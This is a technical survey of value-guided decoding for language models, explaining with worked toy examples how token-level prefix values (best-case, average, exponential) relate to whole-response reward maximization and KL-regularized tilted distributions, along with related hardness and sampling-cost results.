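# When Token-by-Token Value Guidance Recovers Near-Optimal Whole Responses

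## Token-by-token choices and whole-response goals

Value-guided decoding is a family of methods that steer a language model as it writes, without changing its weights. At each step, a separate function scores the candidates for the next word, and the procedure favours those that score well. Developers use these methods to make output safer, more helpful or more often correct, and they can adjust the strength of the steering for each request. Their goal, however, is usually a property of the finished text, such as a correct proof or a polite answer. The central theoretical question is when word-by-word choices produce a complete response that meets such a goal.

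Some methods avoid the question by working with complete responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) contrasts sequence-level methods, which sample several full responses and keep the highest-scoring one, with token-level methods, which modify the next-token probabilities during generation. Sampling full responses is simple but wastes computation when good ones are rare. Token-level steering can avoid that waste if its scores identify promising beginnings.

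### Tokens, prefixes and rewards

A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$, the model produces a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ of $H$ tokens. The part already on the page after $h$ tokens, $y_{1:h}$, is a prefix. The base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen language model underneath the steering. It supplies a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the prefix, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response:

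$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}).$$

Any distribution over responses can be factored into next-token probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drawing the first token, then the second given the first, and so on, samples exactly from the whole-sequence distribution. The difficulty is therefore in finding the next-token probabilities that match a goal about whole responses, not in writing one token at a time.

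That goal is expressed as a reward $r(x, y)$, a number assigned to the finished response. It may come from a reward model trained on human preferences, or it may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists as a main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning that a language model's reward usually covers the full completion, whereas an agent in the ordinary setting often receives reward at every step. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention by setting the reward to zero for every token before the end-of-sequence marker. A prefix therefore has no reward of its own, and any score for it has to reflect something about how the response might end.

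In a toy example, every response is two tokens long, the vocabulary contains only A and B, and the base model picks each with probability 1/2 at both steps.

| Response | Base-model probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 1 |
| AB | 1/4 | 0 |
| BA | 1/4 | 0.6 |
| BB | 1/4 | 0.6 |

A response that starts with A is either the best or the worst of the four, while any response that starts with B falls in between.

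### Two goals for the whole response

The simpler sequence-level objective is to find a response $y$ with the largest reward $r(x, y)$. In the toy case, that response is AA. In real cases, nobody can list all the candidates, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

Maximum reward is also often the wrong thing to want. A learned reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a search that pushes its score as high as possible tends to find text that exploits the imperfections. Most alignment work therefore adds a penalty for straying from the base model and maximizes

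$$J_\beta(\pi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of the steered model's responses and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ holds the steered model close to the base model; a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

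$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The LessWrong post *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* explains KL divergence as extra surprise. The surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rarer events are more surprising. The divergence is the average surprise of a reader who expects text from the base model but receives text from the steered one, minus the average surprise of a reader who knows the steered model's true probabilities. If the steered model always writes AA, the informed reader is never surprised, but the other reader gave AA a probability of 1/4, so the divergence is $\log 4$, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms.

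The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. With the base model first, the divergence to the always-AA model is infinite, because the base model sometimes writes BB and the always-AA model never does. With the steered model first, as in $J_\beta$, the penalty falls on responses that the steered model writes much more often than the base model does, and it is infinite if the steered model ever writes text that the base model never would. The whole-response divergence equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the text that $\pi$ produces. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the regularized objective in this summed form in *Q♯*.

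The best distribution for $J_\beta$ has a closed form, the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

It takes the base model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. The proof is short, and Lambert goes through it line by line. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^\star / \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of the reward in $J_\beta$, and the base-model terms cancel:

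$$J_\beta(\pi; x) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, $\pi^\star$ is the unique maximizer.

At $\beta = 0.25$, the tilted distribution in the toy case gives AA a probability of 0.703, BA and BB 0.142 each, and AB 0.013. The expected reward is 0.87, up from 0.55 under the base model, with a divergence of 0.53. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on AA and the regularized goal approaches plain reward maximization, while increasing $\beta$ brings the tilted distribution closer to the base model.

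The same solution also maximizes expected reward within a fixed "KL budget". Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this equivalence to trace a frontier, the highest expected reward that any method can reach at each budget. They prove that the gain over the base model at the optimum equals $\beta$ times the sum of the two divergences between $\pi^\star$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, one in each direction. In the toy case these are 0.53 and 0.77, and a quarter of their sum is the gain of 0.32. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the frontier, while three standard training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of it.

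### Three values of a prefix

To steer by prefixes, a method needs a number for each of them. Three definitions matter, and each summarizes the possible endings in its own way:

$$V_{\max}(x, y_{1:h}) = \max_{y_{h+1:H}} r(x, y), \qquad V_{\text{avg}}(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x, y) \mid y_{1:h}],$$

$$V_{\exp}(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \mid y_{1:h}\big].$$

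$V_{\max}$ is the best-case value, the highest reward that any completion of the prefix can reach. It does not depend on how likely that completion is, so a prefix that leads to an excellent ending one time in a billion scores as high as a prefix that nearly always leads to one.

$V_{\text{avg}}$ is the average value, the expected reward when the base model completes the prefix. It is appealing because a developer can estimate it by letting the base model finish many prefixes, recording the rewards and training a predictor on the results, as Mudgal and colleagues do in controlled decoding. The best-case value can't be reliably estimated this way, because a few sampled endings may easily miss the best one.

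The exponential value, $V_{\exp}$, is also an average over the base model's completions, but of $e^{r/\beta}$ rather than $r$, so high-reward completions count out of proportion to their frequency. It is the value that yields exact samples from the tilted distribution. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) base their analysis of stepwise sampling on it in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

For the first token of the toy case at $\beta = 0.25$, the three definitions give these numbers:

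| First token | Best-case value | Average value | Exponential value | $\beta \log$ of the exponential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 0.60 |

The exponential value of A is about 27.8, the mean of $e^4 \approx 54.6$ for the ending with reward 1 and $e^0 = 1$ for the ending with reward 0. The exponential value of B is about 11.0, because both of its endings contribute $e^{2.4}$. So the best-case and exponential values favour A, and the average value favours B. This disagreement comes entirely from the definitions, since none of the values are estimated.

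The last column of the table converts the exponential value to the scale of rewards. Zhou and colleagues show that $\beta \log V_{\exp}$ is the highest regularized reward (expected reward minus $\beta$ times the further KL divergence) that any way of continuing from that prefix can achieve. Their argument relies on the fact that adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix.

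On this scale the exponential value lies between the best-case and average values, approaching the first as $\beta$ goes to zero and the second as $\beta$ grows. For A it falls from 1 to 0.5 as $\beta$ increases, while for B it stays at 0.6 because the second token does not affect the reward. The two tokens tie at a $\beta$ of about 1.22. With a weaker penalty, A is the better start because it offers a chance of a perfect response. With a stronger penalty, B is better because the steered model cannot move far enough from the base model's even odds after A.

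### Taking the top token or sampling

A prefix score still leaves open how to use it. Greedy steering takes the next token with the highest score every time and never goes back on a choice. Stepwise sampling draws the next token at random, from base-model probabilities reweighted by the score:

$$\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \cdot w(x, y_{1:h}).$$

The weight $w$ must be non-negative. A score on the reward scale, such as the average value, is usually converted to $w = e^{V_{\text{avg}}/\beta}$, whereas the exponential value can be used as the weight directly. With weights of 27.8 and 11.0 and equal base-model probabilities, stepwise sampling starts the toy response with A about 72% of the time, while greedy steering on the same two numbers always starts with A.

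The two procedures suit different goals. Greedy steering by the exact best-case value always finds a response with the maximum reward, because at every prefix at least one next token keeps the best remaining reward within reach. But apart from ties, it gives the same response each time, so it cannot reproduce a tilted distribution that spreads probability over several responses. Rohatgi and colleagues treat guided generation mainly as a sampling problem. They note that ordinary post-training tries to keep the base model's range of abilities, and they cite experiments in which sampling was more robust than search to imperfect scores.

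In the toy case, greedy steering by the best-case or the exponential value produces AA, which has a reward of 1. Greedy steering by the average value starts with B, after which the reward can be at most 0.6.

### What "near-optimal" can mean

Exact prefix values are rarely available, so most results in this area guarantee only that a method comes close to the whole-response goal, and the measure of closeness differs between results.

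The usual measure for plain reward maximization is the approximation ratio, the reward that a method is guaranteed to reach as a fraction of the best possible reward. The ratio only makes sense when rewards are non-negative, and it depends on where their zero lies. In the toy case, a response with reward 0.6 has a ratio of 0.6 because the best possible reward is 1. Adding 1 to every reward changes the ratio to 1.6/2, or 0.8, even though the responses are the same. Such shifts don't change the tilted distribution, because the extra factor, here $e^{1/\beta}$, appears in both its numerator and its denominator.

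For the regularized goal the natural measure is regret, the shortfall $J_\beta(\pi^\star; x) - J_\beta(\pi; x)$. The identity used to derive the tilted distribution gives it at once:

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star; x) - J_\beta(\pi; x) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Rohatgi and colleagues conclude from this that regularized optimization and approximate sampling from $\pi^\star$ are the same task. But when $\beta$ is small, a small regret can correspond to a large divergence. At $\beta = 0.01$, a regret of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 1, which is a substantial difference between two distributions.

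The distance between the distributions can also be measured directly, by KL divergence or by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A total variation distance of 0.05 means that no kind of response, however defined, is more than five percentage points too common or too rare. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the two expected rewards then differ by at most $0.05\,R_{\max}$. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so if the regret is small compared with $\beta$, the distributions must be close.

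*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, 2024) shows that if a method achieves a trade-off between reward and divergence comparable to the optimum, its output distribution must also be close to the optimal distribution in KL divergence.

Some theorems divide the divergence by the length of the response, which is a weaker standard. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution goes to zero as responses get longer. They assume that each step depends only on a limited context, that the reward is a sum of local terms, and that N grows exponentially with length. A total divergence that grew like the square root of the length would also meet this standard, even though the two distributions would be drifting apart.

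A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The next table compares four ways of producing a toy response at $\beta = 0.25$. Because the maximum reward is 1, the expected reward equals the approximation ratio.

| Method | Expected reward | KL from base model | Regret | Total variation distance from $\pi^\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the tilted distribution | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
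| Always write AA | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Sample from the base model | 0.55 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Start with B, then pick either token at random | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Always starting with B earns 0.05 more reward than the unsteered base model, but it has larger regret because that gain is smaller than the penalty for departing from the base model. This conflict between reward and regret grows as the penalty increases. At $\beta = 1$, always writing AA still has a perfect approximation ratio, but its regret is 1.00, compared with 0.06 for the base model, which does not use the reward. Exact sampling from the tilted distribution has no regret at this setting but reaches only 67% of the maximum reward.

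## The prefix value that makes stepwise sampling exact

Stepwise sampling reproduces the tilted distribution exactly if it weights each candidate token by the exponential value of the prefix that the token would create. This holds for every reward and every base model, and the proof is short. But in the worst case, computing these values is as hard as solving the task itself.

### Factorizing the tilted distribution

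Rohatgi and colleagues start from the probability that a response drawn from the tilted distribution begins with a given prefix. This is the sum over all endings of that prefix:

$$\pi^\star(y_{1:h} \mid x) = \sum_{y_{h+1:H}} \pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{y_{h+1:H}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Every response in the sum starts with the same prefix, so the prefix's base-model probability comes out as a common factor. What remains is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's completions, which is the exponential value:

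$$\pi^\star(y_{1:h} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h} \mid x)\, V_{\exp}(x, y_{1:h})}{Z(x)}.$$

The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one. $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving

$$\pi^\star(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\, \frac{V_{\exp}(x, y_{1:h})}{V_{\exp}(x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so this is stepwise sampling with the exponential value as the weight. Multiplying the formula over all $H$ steps gives the tilted distribution, because each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and so cancels.

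In the toy example at $\beta = 0.25$, the steps look like this:

| Prefix | Next token | Base-model probability | Exponential value of the extended prefix | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | A | 0.5 | 27.8 | 0.716 |
| (none) | B | 0.5 | 11.0 | 0.284 |
| A | A | 0.5 | 54.6 | 0.982 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.018 |
| B | A | 0.5 | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.5 | 11.0 | 0.5 |

AA therefore has probability $0.716 \times 0.982 = 0.703$, and the expected reward is $0.703 + 0.284 \times 0.6 = 0.874$. Both match their values under the tilted distribution over complete responses.

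The same derivation covers hard constraints, such as requiring a program to compile. The weight is then 1 for valid responses and 0 for invalid ones, instead of $e^{r/\beta}$. The target becomes the base model conditioned on validity, and the value of a prefix becomes the probability that the base model will complete it into a valid response.

### The soft Bellman recursion

Reinforcement learning reaches the same result by working backwards from the end of the response. Let $Q(x, y_{1:h}) = \beta \log V_{\exp}(x, y_{1:h})$, the exponential value on the scale of rewards. For a complete response, $Q$ equals the reward. For a shorter prefix,

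$$Q(x, y_{1:h}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{h+1} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(x, y_{1:h+1})/\beta}\big].$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over the next actions, and here a smoothed maximum takes its place. The right-hand side is also the solution of a small optimization problem over the next token alone:

$$Q(x, y_{1:h}) = \max_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y_{h+1} \sim p}\big[Q(x, y_{1:h+1})\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:h})\big)\Big\}.$$

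In the toy case, $Q$ before the first token is 0.74, the highest regularized reward that any distribution over the four responses can reach.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive the soft Bellman equation from the chain rule of probability. They prove a one-to-one correspondence between rewards, written as sums of per-token terms, and next-token scores. Computing the scores from the rewards requires a backward pass through all prefixes, but computing the rewards from the scores requires no recursion. Any next-token distribution $\pi$ that assigns probability only to tokens the base model can produce is the exact solution for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so showing that a steered model is optimal for some reward is no evidence that it serves the intended goal.

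In many reinforcement-learning problems an action leads to a random next state, and the recursion needs a further expectation over those states, inside the exponential. Language generation doesn't have this complication, because appending a token has only one possible result. Zhou and colleagues use this to substitute the recursion into itself until it reaches the end of the response:

$$e^{Q(x, y_{1:h})/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(x, y_{1:h+1})/\beta} \mid y_{1:h}\big] = \dots = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y_{1:h}\big].$$

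The nested steps collapse into a single average over the base model's completions.

The collapse fails when something other than the model affects the outcome. Suppose that after the token A, a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. Steering the model can't change the coin flip, so A is worth 0.5. But the formula, which averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the coin's outcomes, gives 0.83, as if the model could bias the coin by incurring a KL penalty. The formula would therefore favour A over B, even though B is worth 0.60. A model that calls a search engine or waits for a user's reply partway through its response could face the same problem.

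For ordinary text, the collapse means that a developer needs no dynamic programming to learn the values. As with the average value, a predictor can learn from responses that the base model has finished, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $r$ as the target. That target stays fixed, whereas methods based on the recursion fit each value to other estimates that are themselves changing. Zhou and colleagues go one step further and learn the whole distribution of final rewards for each prefix. From that distribution they can calculate the exponential value at any $\beta$ without retraining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the distribution reduces to one number, the base model's chance $p$ of finishing correctly, and

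$$V_{\exp} = 1 + p\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

### The best-case value and maximum reward

For plain reward maximization, the best-case value plays the corresponding role. The best ending of a prefix has to begin with some token, so

$$V_{\max}(x, y_{1:h}) = \max_{y_{h+1}} V_{\max}(x, y_{1:h+1}).$$

At every step, greedy steering picks a token that attains this maximum, so the value stays at the maximum reward until the response is complete. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the soft Bellman equation becomes this recursion, restricted to tokens with nonzero probability under the base model.

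Neither proof assumes anything about how the reward depends on the tokens, so neither needs diminishing returns. Suppose the reward is 1 for one exact password of $H$ tokens and 0 for everything else. The correct last token adds 1 to the reward if all the earlier tokens are correct and adds nothing otherwise, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Greedy steering still produces the password, because the best-case value already reflects how later tokens combine with earlier ones. It is 1 for each correct prefix and 0 for each incorrect one.

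### The computation that exact values save

Sampling complete responses would eventually find the password too, but it would take far longer. Rohatgi and colleagues explain the difference with two coverage coefficients, which measure how much the tilted distribution raises the probability of a response or of a token:

$$C_{\text{seq}}(x) = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{act}}(x) = \max_{h,\, y_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^\star(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

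Whole-response rejection sampling draws a complete response from the base model, accepts it with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and otherwise starts again. The number of responses it draws is proportional to the sequence-level coefficient, $C_{\text{seq}}$. Token-level rejection sampling draws one token, accepts it with probability proportional to its exponential value, and moves to the next position. It draws about $C_{\text{act}} \times H$ tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the toy case, the coefficients are 2.81 for responses and 1.96 for tokens, so the choice of method makes little difference.

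This matters a great deal for long responses because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Even if every token ratio is at most 2, the ratio for a response of $H$ tokens can reach $2^H$. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes $D$ random bits and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Drawing whole strings until one is acceptable takes $2^D D$ calls to the base model on average, while checking each bit with an exact verifier before generating the next takes $2D$. For 30 bits, drawing whole strings takes about 32 billion calls on average, and checking each bit takes 60.

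Searching complete responses more cleverly can't, in general, keep the number of evaluations from growing in proportion to the sequence-level coefficient. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for algorithms that can sample from the base model and evaluate finished responses but have no prefix values. They hide a random set of rewarded responses among the $2^H$ bit strings. Until an algorithm evaluates one of them, it can't distinguish this problem from one in which no response earns a reward. The tilted distributions for the two problems are at least 0.8 apart in total variation distance, so a single output distribution can't be close to both.

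The exponential gap requires a strong tilt. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ is at least 1, so the sequence-level coefficient is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ at any length. At $\beta = 0.25$ this limit is 55, and a developer could feasibly sample complete responses. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is about $10^{43}$, and under hard constraints the coefficient has no such limit.

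Rohatgi and colleagues also state that the token-level coefficient never exceeds the sequence-level one. This isn't always true under their definition, because the token-level coefficient is a maximum over all prefixes, including rare ones. Suppose the base model starts half its responses with A and half with B. Every response that starts with A is valid, but after B only one token, with probability 1/1000, gives a valid response. Conditioning on validity about doubles the probability of each valid response, but after B it multiplies the probability of that token by 1,000. The worst-case coefficient can therefore overstate the average running time of token-level sampling, since only about one valid response in a thousand starts with B.

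### Why exact values can be out of reach

A prefix value is an average or a maximum over every possible ending, and the number of endings grows exponentially with the remaining length. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, note that dynamic programming offers a shortcut when both the base model and the constraint need only a bounded summary of the prefix. An older model that uses only the last few words meets this condition, and so does a constraint that a finite-state machine can check. A modern language model's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, so in general no such summary exists.

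*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) uses the satisfiability problem (SAT) to prove that the difficulty is real. SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard, meaning a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

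The construction uses bit strings that encode a formula followed by a solution to it. Checking a complete string is easy. Each valid string of length $n$ has weight $(1/3)^{n+1}$, the probability that a trivial base model would write it if it chose uniformly among 0, 1 and stopping at every step. The resulting distribution is therefore the trivial model conditioned on validity, which is one of the simplest examples of a tilted distribution.

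Suppose the prefix contains only a formula, and a sampler needs the probability that the next bit, which is the first bit of a solution, is 1. To test whether a formula $\varphi$ has a solution, we can build a new formula with an extra variable at the front, which is true if all its variables are false, or if the extra variable is true and the others solve $\varphi$. The new formula always has a solution, so the next-bit probability is well defined, and the first bit of a solution can be 1 exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution. Anyone who could compute these probabilities quickly could therefore solve SAT quickly.

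More training doesn't get around the result, which covers any model whose parameter count and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the string, regardless of training time or data. The result assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. P/poly allows algorithms to use information worked out in advance for each input length, such as trained parameters. Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues prove that for some distributions even a randomized model can't reliably approximate the non-zero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) assumes only P ≠ NP to prove a related theorem for models without such advance information. It shows that for some efficient base model and some easily checked constraint, no efficient next-token model of this kind can produce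 exactly the set of valid responses.

In the SAT construction, the base model is trivial and all the complexity is in the constraint. Pachet and Roy do the reverse. Their constraint only fixes the response's length, but their base model writes $m$ random bits and stops if they satisfy a formula. Otherwise it writes one more symbol before stopping. The probability that it stops right after the bits is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$. Computing that probability exactly means counting the solutions, which is #P-hard and at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. They also prove that finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard.

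These constructions use hard constraints, but exact values are no easier to compute at a finite $\beta$. With a reward of 1 or 0, anyone who knows the exponential value can solve $V_{\exp} = 1 + p(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ for the success probability $p$. Approximating the value is easier. At $\beta = 0.25$, with rewards between 0 and 1, averaging over about 5,000 completions of a prefix gives a typical error of around 5% or less. Repeating this for every candidate token takes a lot of computation, and small errors can build up over a long response, but the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the response's length. The number of completions needed grows roughly as $e^{1/\beta}$, so the worst cases involve hard constraints or a very small $\beta$.

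The order of the text can also determine whether a problem is easy or hard. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state the product m of two random primes and then its prime factors. A program that composes the whole document can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model writing from left to right has to complete "The prime factors of m are" after m is already written, so accurate next-token sampling would mean factoring large numbers.

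Lin and colleagues show that a model can recover some of the lost power by writing hidden text before the visible response. In the factoring example, a model could choose its primes in a private scratchpad and then write out the document. This doesn't help if the number comes from the user's prompt, because the model can't choose the primes.

### Exact verifiers of partial text

Botta and colleagues study what a method gains from having the missing values. Their process verifier takes a prefix and returns 1 if some completion satisfies the constraint, and 0 otherwise. This is the best-case value when the reward is 1 or 0. If the base model gives every string nonzero probability, a method can test each possible next token with the verifier and keep one that passes. This takes at most as many tests as the vocabulary size times the response length.

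Without a verifier, the same task can be intractable even with a very simple base model. Botta and colleagues prove this with the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection from a list of whole numbers that adds up to a given total. Each bit of the response encodes whether one number is included. Checking a finished selection takes one sum, but finding a correct one is NP-hard. Computing the verifier is also NP-hard, because its output for the empty prefix shows whether a correct selection exists.

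Another result needs no assumption about NP. A valid string has $D$ bits, contains an even number of 1s, and is one the base model could write. The base model picks the first $D-1$ bits at random, then adds a final bit that makes the number of 1s even if those bits match a secret string and odd otherwise. Trying a wrong beginning only rules out that candidate, so every algorithm needs on the order of $2^{D-1}$ queries in the worst case. A verifier would have to use information about both the base model and the constraint to help, because one that checked only the parity rule would accept every unfinished prefix.

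Even with a perfect yes-or-no verifier, a sampler can produce valid strings with the wrong probabilities. Botta and colleagues again use random bits and require at least one to be 0. For two bits, the valid strings are 00, 01 and 10, and an exact sampler would produce each with probability 1/3. The verifier accepts either first bit, so a sampler that relies on it starts with 1 half the time. It then has to write 0, so 10 has probability 1/2 and the other two strings have 1/4 each. The exact value is 1 for a first bit of 0 and 1/2 for a first bit of 1, because half the endings after a 1 are invalid.

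The bias can be much larger. In the earlier case where all responses starting with A are valid but only one in a thousand starting with B is, the verifier accepts both tokens. A sampler guided by it would start with B half the time, while B comes first about 0.1% of the time under the exact conditional distribution. A sampler can find a valid ending if it knows whether one exists, but to match a distribution it also needs the total probability of the valid endings.

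### The same identity in diffusion models

The same identity applies to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. There it is called Doob's h-transform, and $h$ is the expected value of $e^{r/\beta}$ for the finished image, given the current noisy one. Exact guidance adds a push at each step in the direction that increases $\log h$ fastest.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, note that estimating this push from a finite number of samples generally introduces bias, because of the logarithm. They replace it with the direction in which the expected reward itself increases fastest, which they can estimate without bias when the goal is a high average reward. This direction no longer gives the exact solution, but they prove that it improves on the unguided model. The KL penalty offsets half of the gain in reward, so the regularized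 objective rises by the other half. For a variant with an entropy term, they also prove convergence to the optimum under further assumptions.

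## Controlled decoding with the average reward

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues first posted in 2023, steers with the average value instead of the exponential value. The average value is easier to learn, and with exact values the method never does worse than the base model on the regularized objective. But it doesn't in general sample from the tilted distribution, and it can favour the wrong token even when every value is exact.

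### The one-step objective

At each prefix, Mudgal and colleagues choose the next-token distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{h+1} \sim p}\big[V_{\text{avg}}(x, y_{1:h+1})\big] - V_{\text{avg}}(x, y_{1:h}) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:h})\big).$$

The first two terms are the advantage, the amount by which $p$ raises the expected final reward compared with letting the base model pick the token. The solution is

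$$\pi_{\text{CD}}(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h})\, e^{V_{\text{avg}}(x, y_{1:h+1})/\beta}.$$

In practice, a program adds $V_{\text{avg}}/\beta$ to the log-probability of each candidate token and renormalizes.

The soft Bellman equation contains almost the same one-step problem, but with $Q = \beta \log V_{\exp}$ in place of $V_{\text{avg}}$. The average value is the expected reward if the base model writes the rest of the response, so the rule is exactly optimal for steering one token and then stopping. Controlled decoding steers every token, but the rule doesn't account for what later steering could gain. Mudgal and colleagues note that their tokenwise formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" used to design standard training methods, although they compare the methods on whole-response reward and divergence.

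Summing over the steps shows that controlled decoding does no worse than the base model. Along any response, the changes in $V_{\text{avg}}$ from one prefix to the next sum to the final reward minus the base model's expected reward. The total improvement in $J_\beta$ is therefore the expected sum of the one-step objectives. Each objective has a maximum of at least zero, because choosing $p = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives zero.

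### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

The prefix scorer is a model $V_\theta$ that estimates the average value. One way to train it is to take responses that the base model has finished and fit the final reward from every prefix along the way:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{h} \big(V_\theta(x, y_{1:h}) - r(x, y)\big)^2.$$

The conditional mean, here $V_{\text{avg}}$, minimizes the expected squared error. Mudgal and colleagues call this version CD-FUDGE. They prove that, under regularity assumptions, stochastic gradient descent on this loss converges to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which uses the true average values as targets.

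Their other version, CD-Q, uses the ordinary Bellman equation:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{h+1} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[V_{\text{avg}}(x, y_{1:h+1})\big].$$

In CD-Q, the scorer's target for an unfinished prefix is the average of its own predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by their base-model probabilities. The target for a complete response is the reward. The training text can come from any source because the base model's probabilities are already used to compute the average. In an experiment with response length as the reward, the CD-Q scorer gave less noisy predictions than the CD-FUDGE scorer, even though CD-Q's targets change during training.

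### The missing variance term

Controlled decoding exponentiates the average reward, $e^{\mathbb{E}[r]/\beta}$, while the exact rule averages the exponentiated reward, $\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$. On the scale of rewards, the difference has a standard expansion:

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} + \cdots$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value, and $\sigma^2$ and $\kappa_3$ are the variance and third central moment of the reward over the base model's completions. Controlled decoding keeps only $\mu$. The variance term raises the score of a prefix whose completions differ in quality, because later steering can shift probability towards the good ones.

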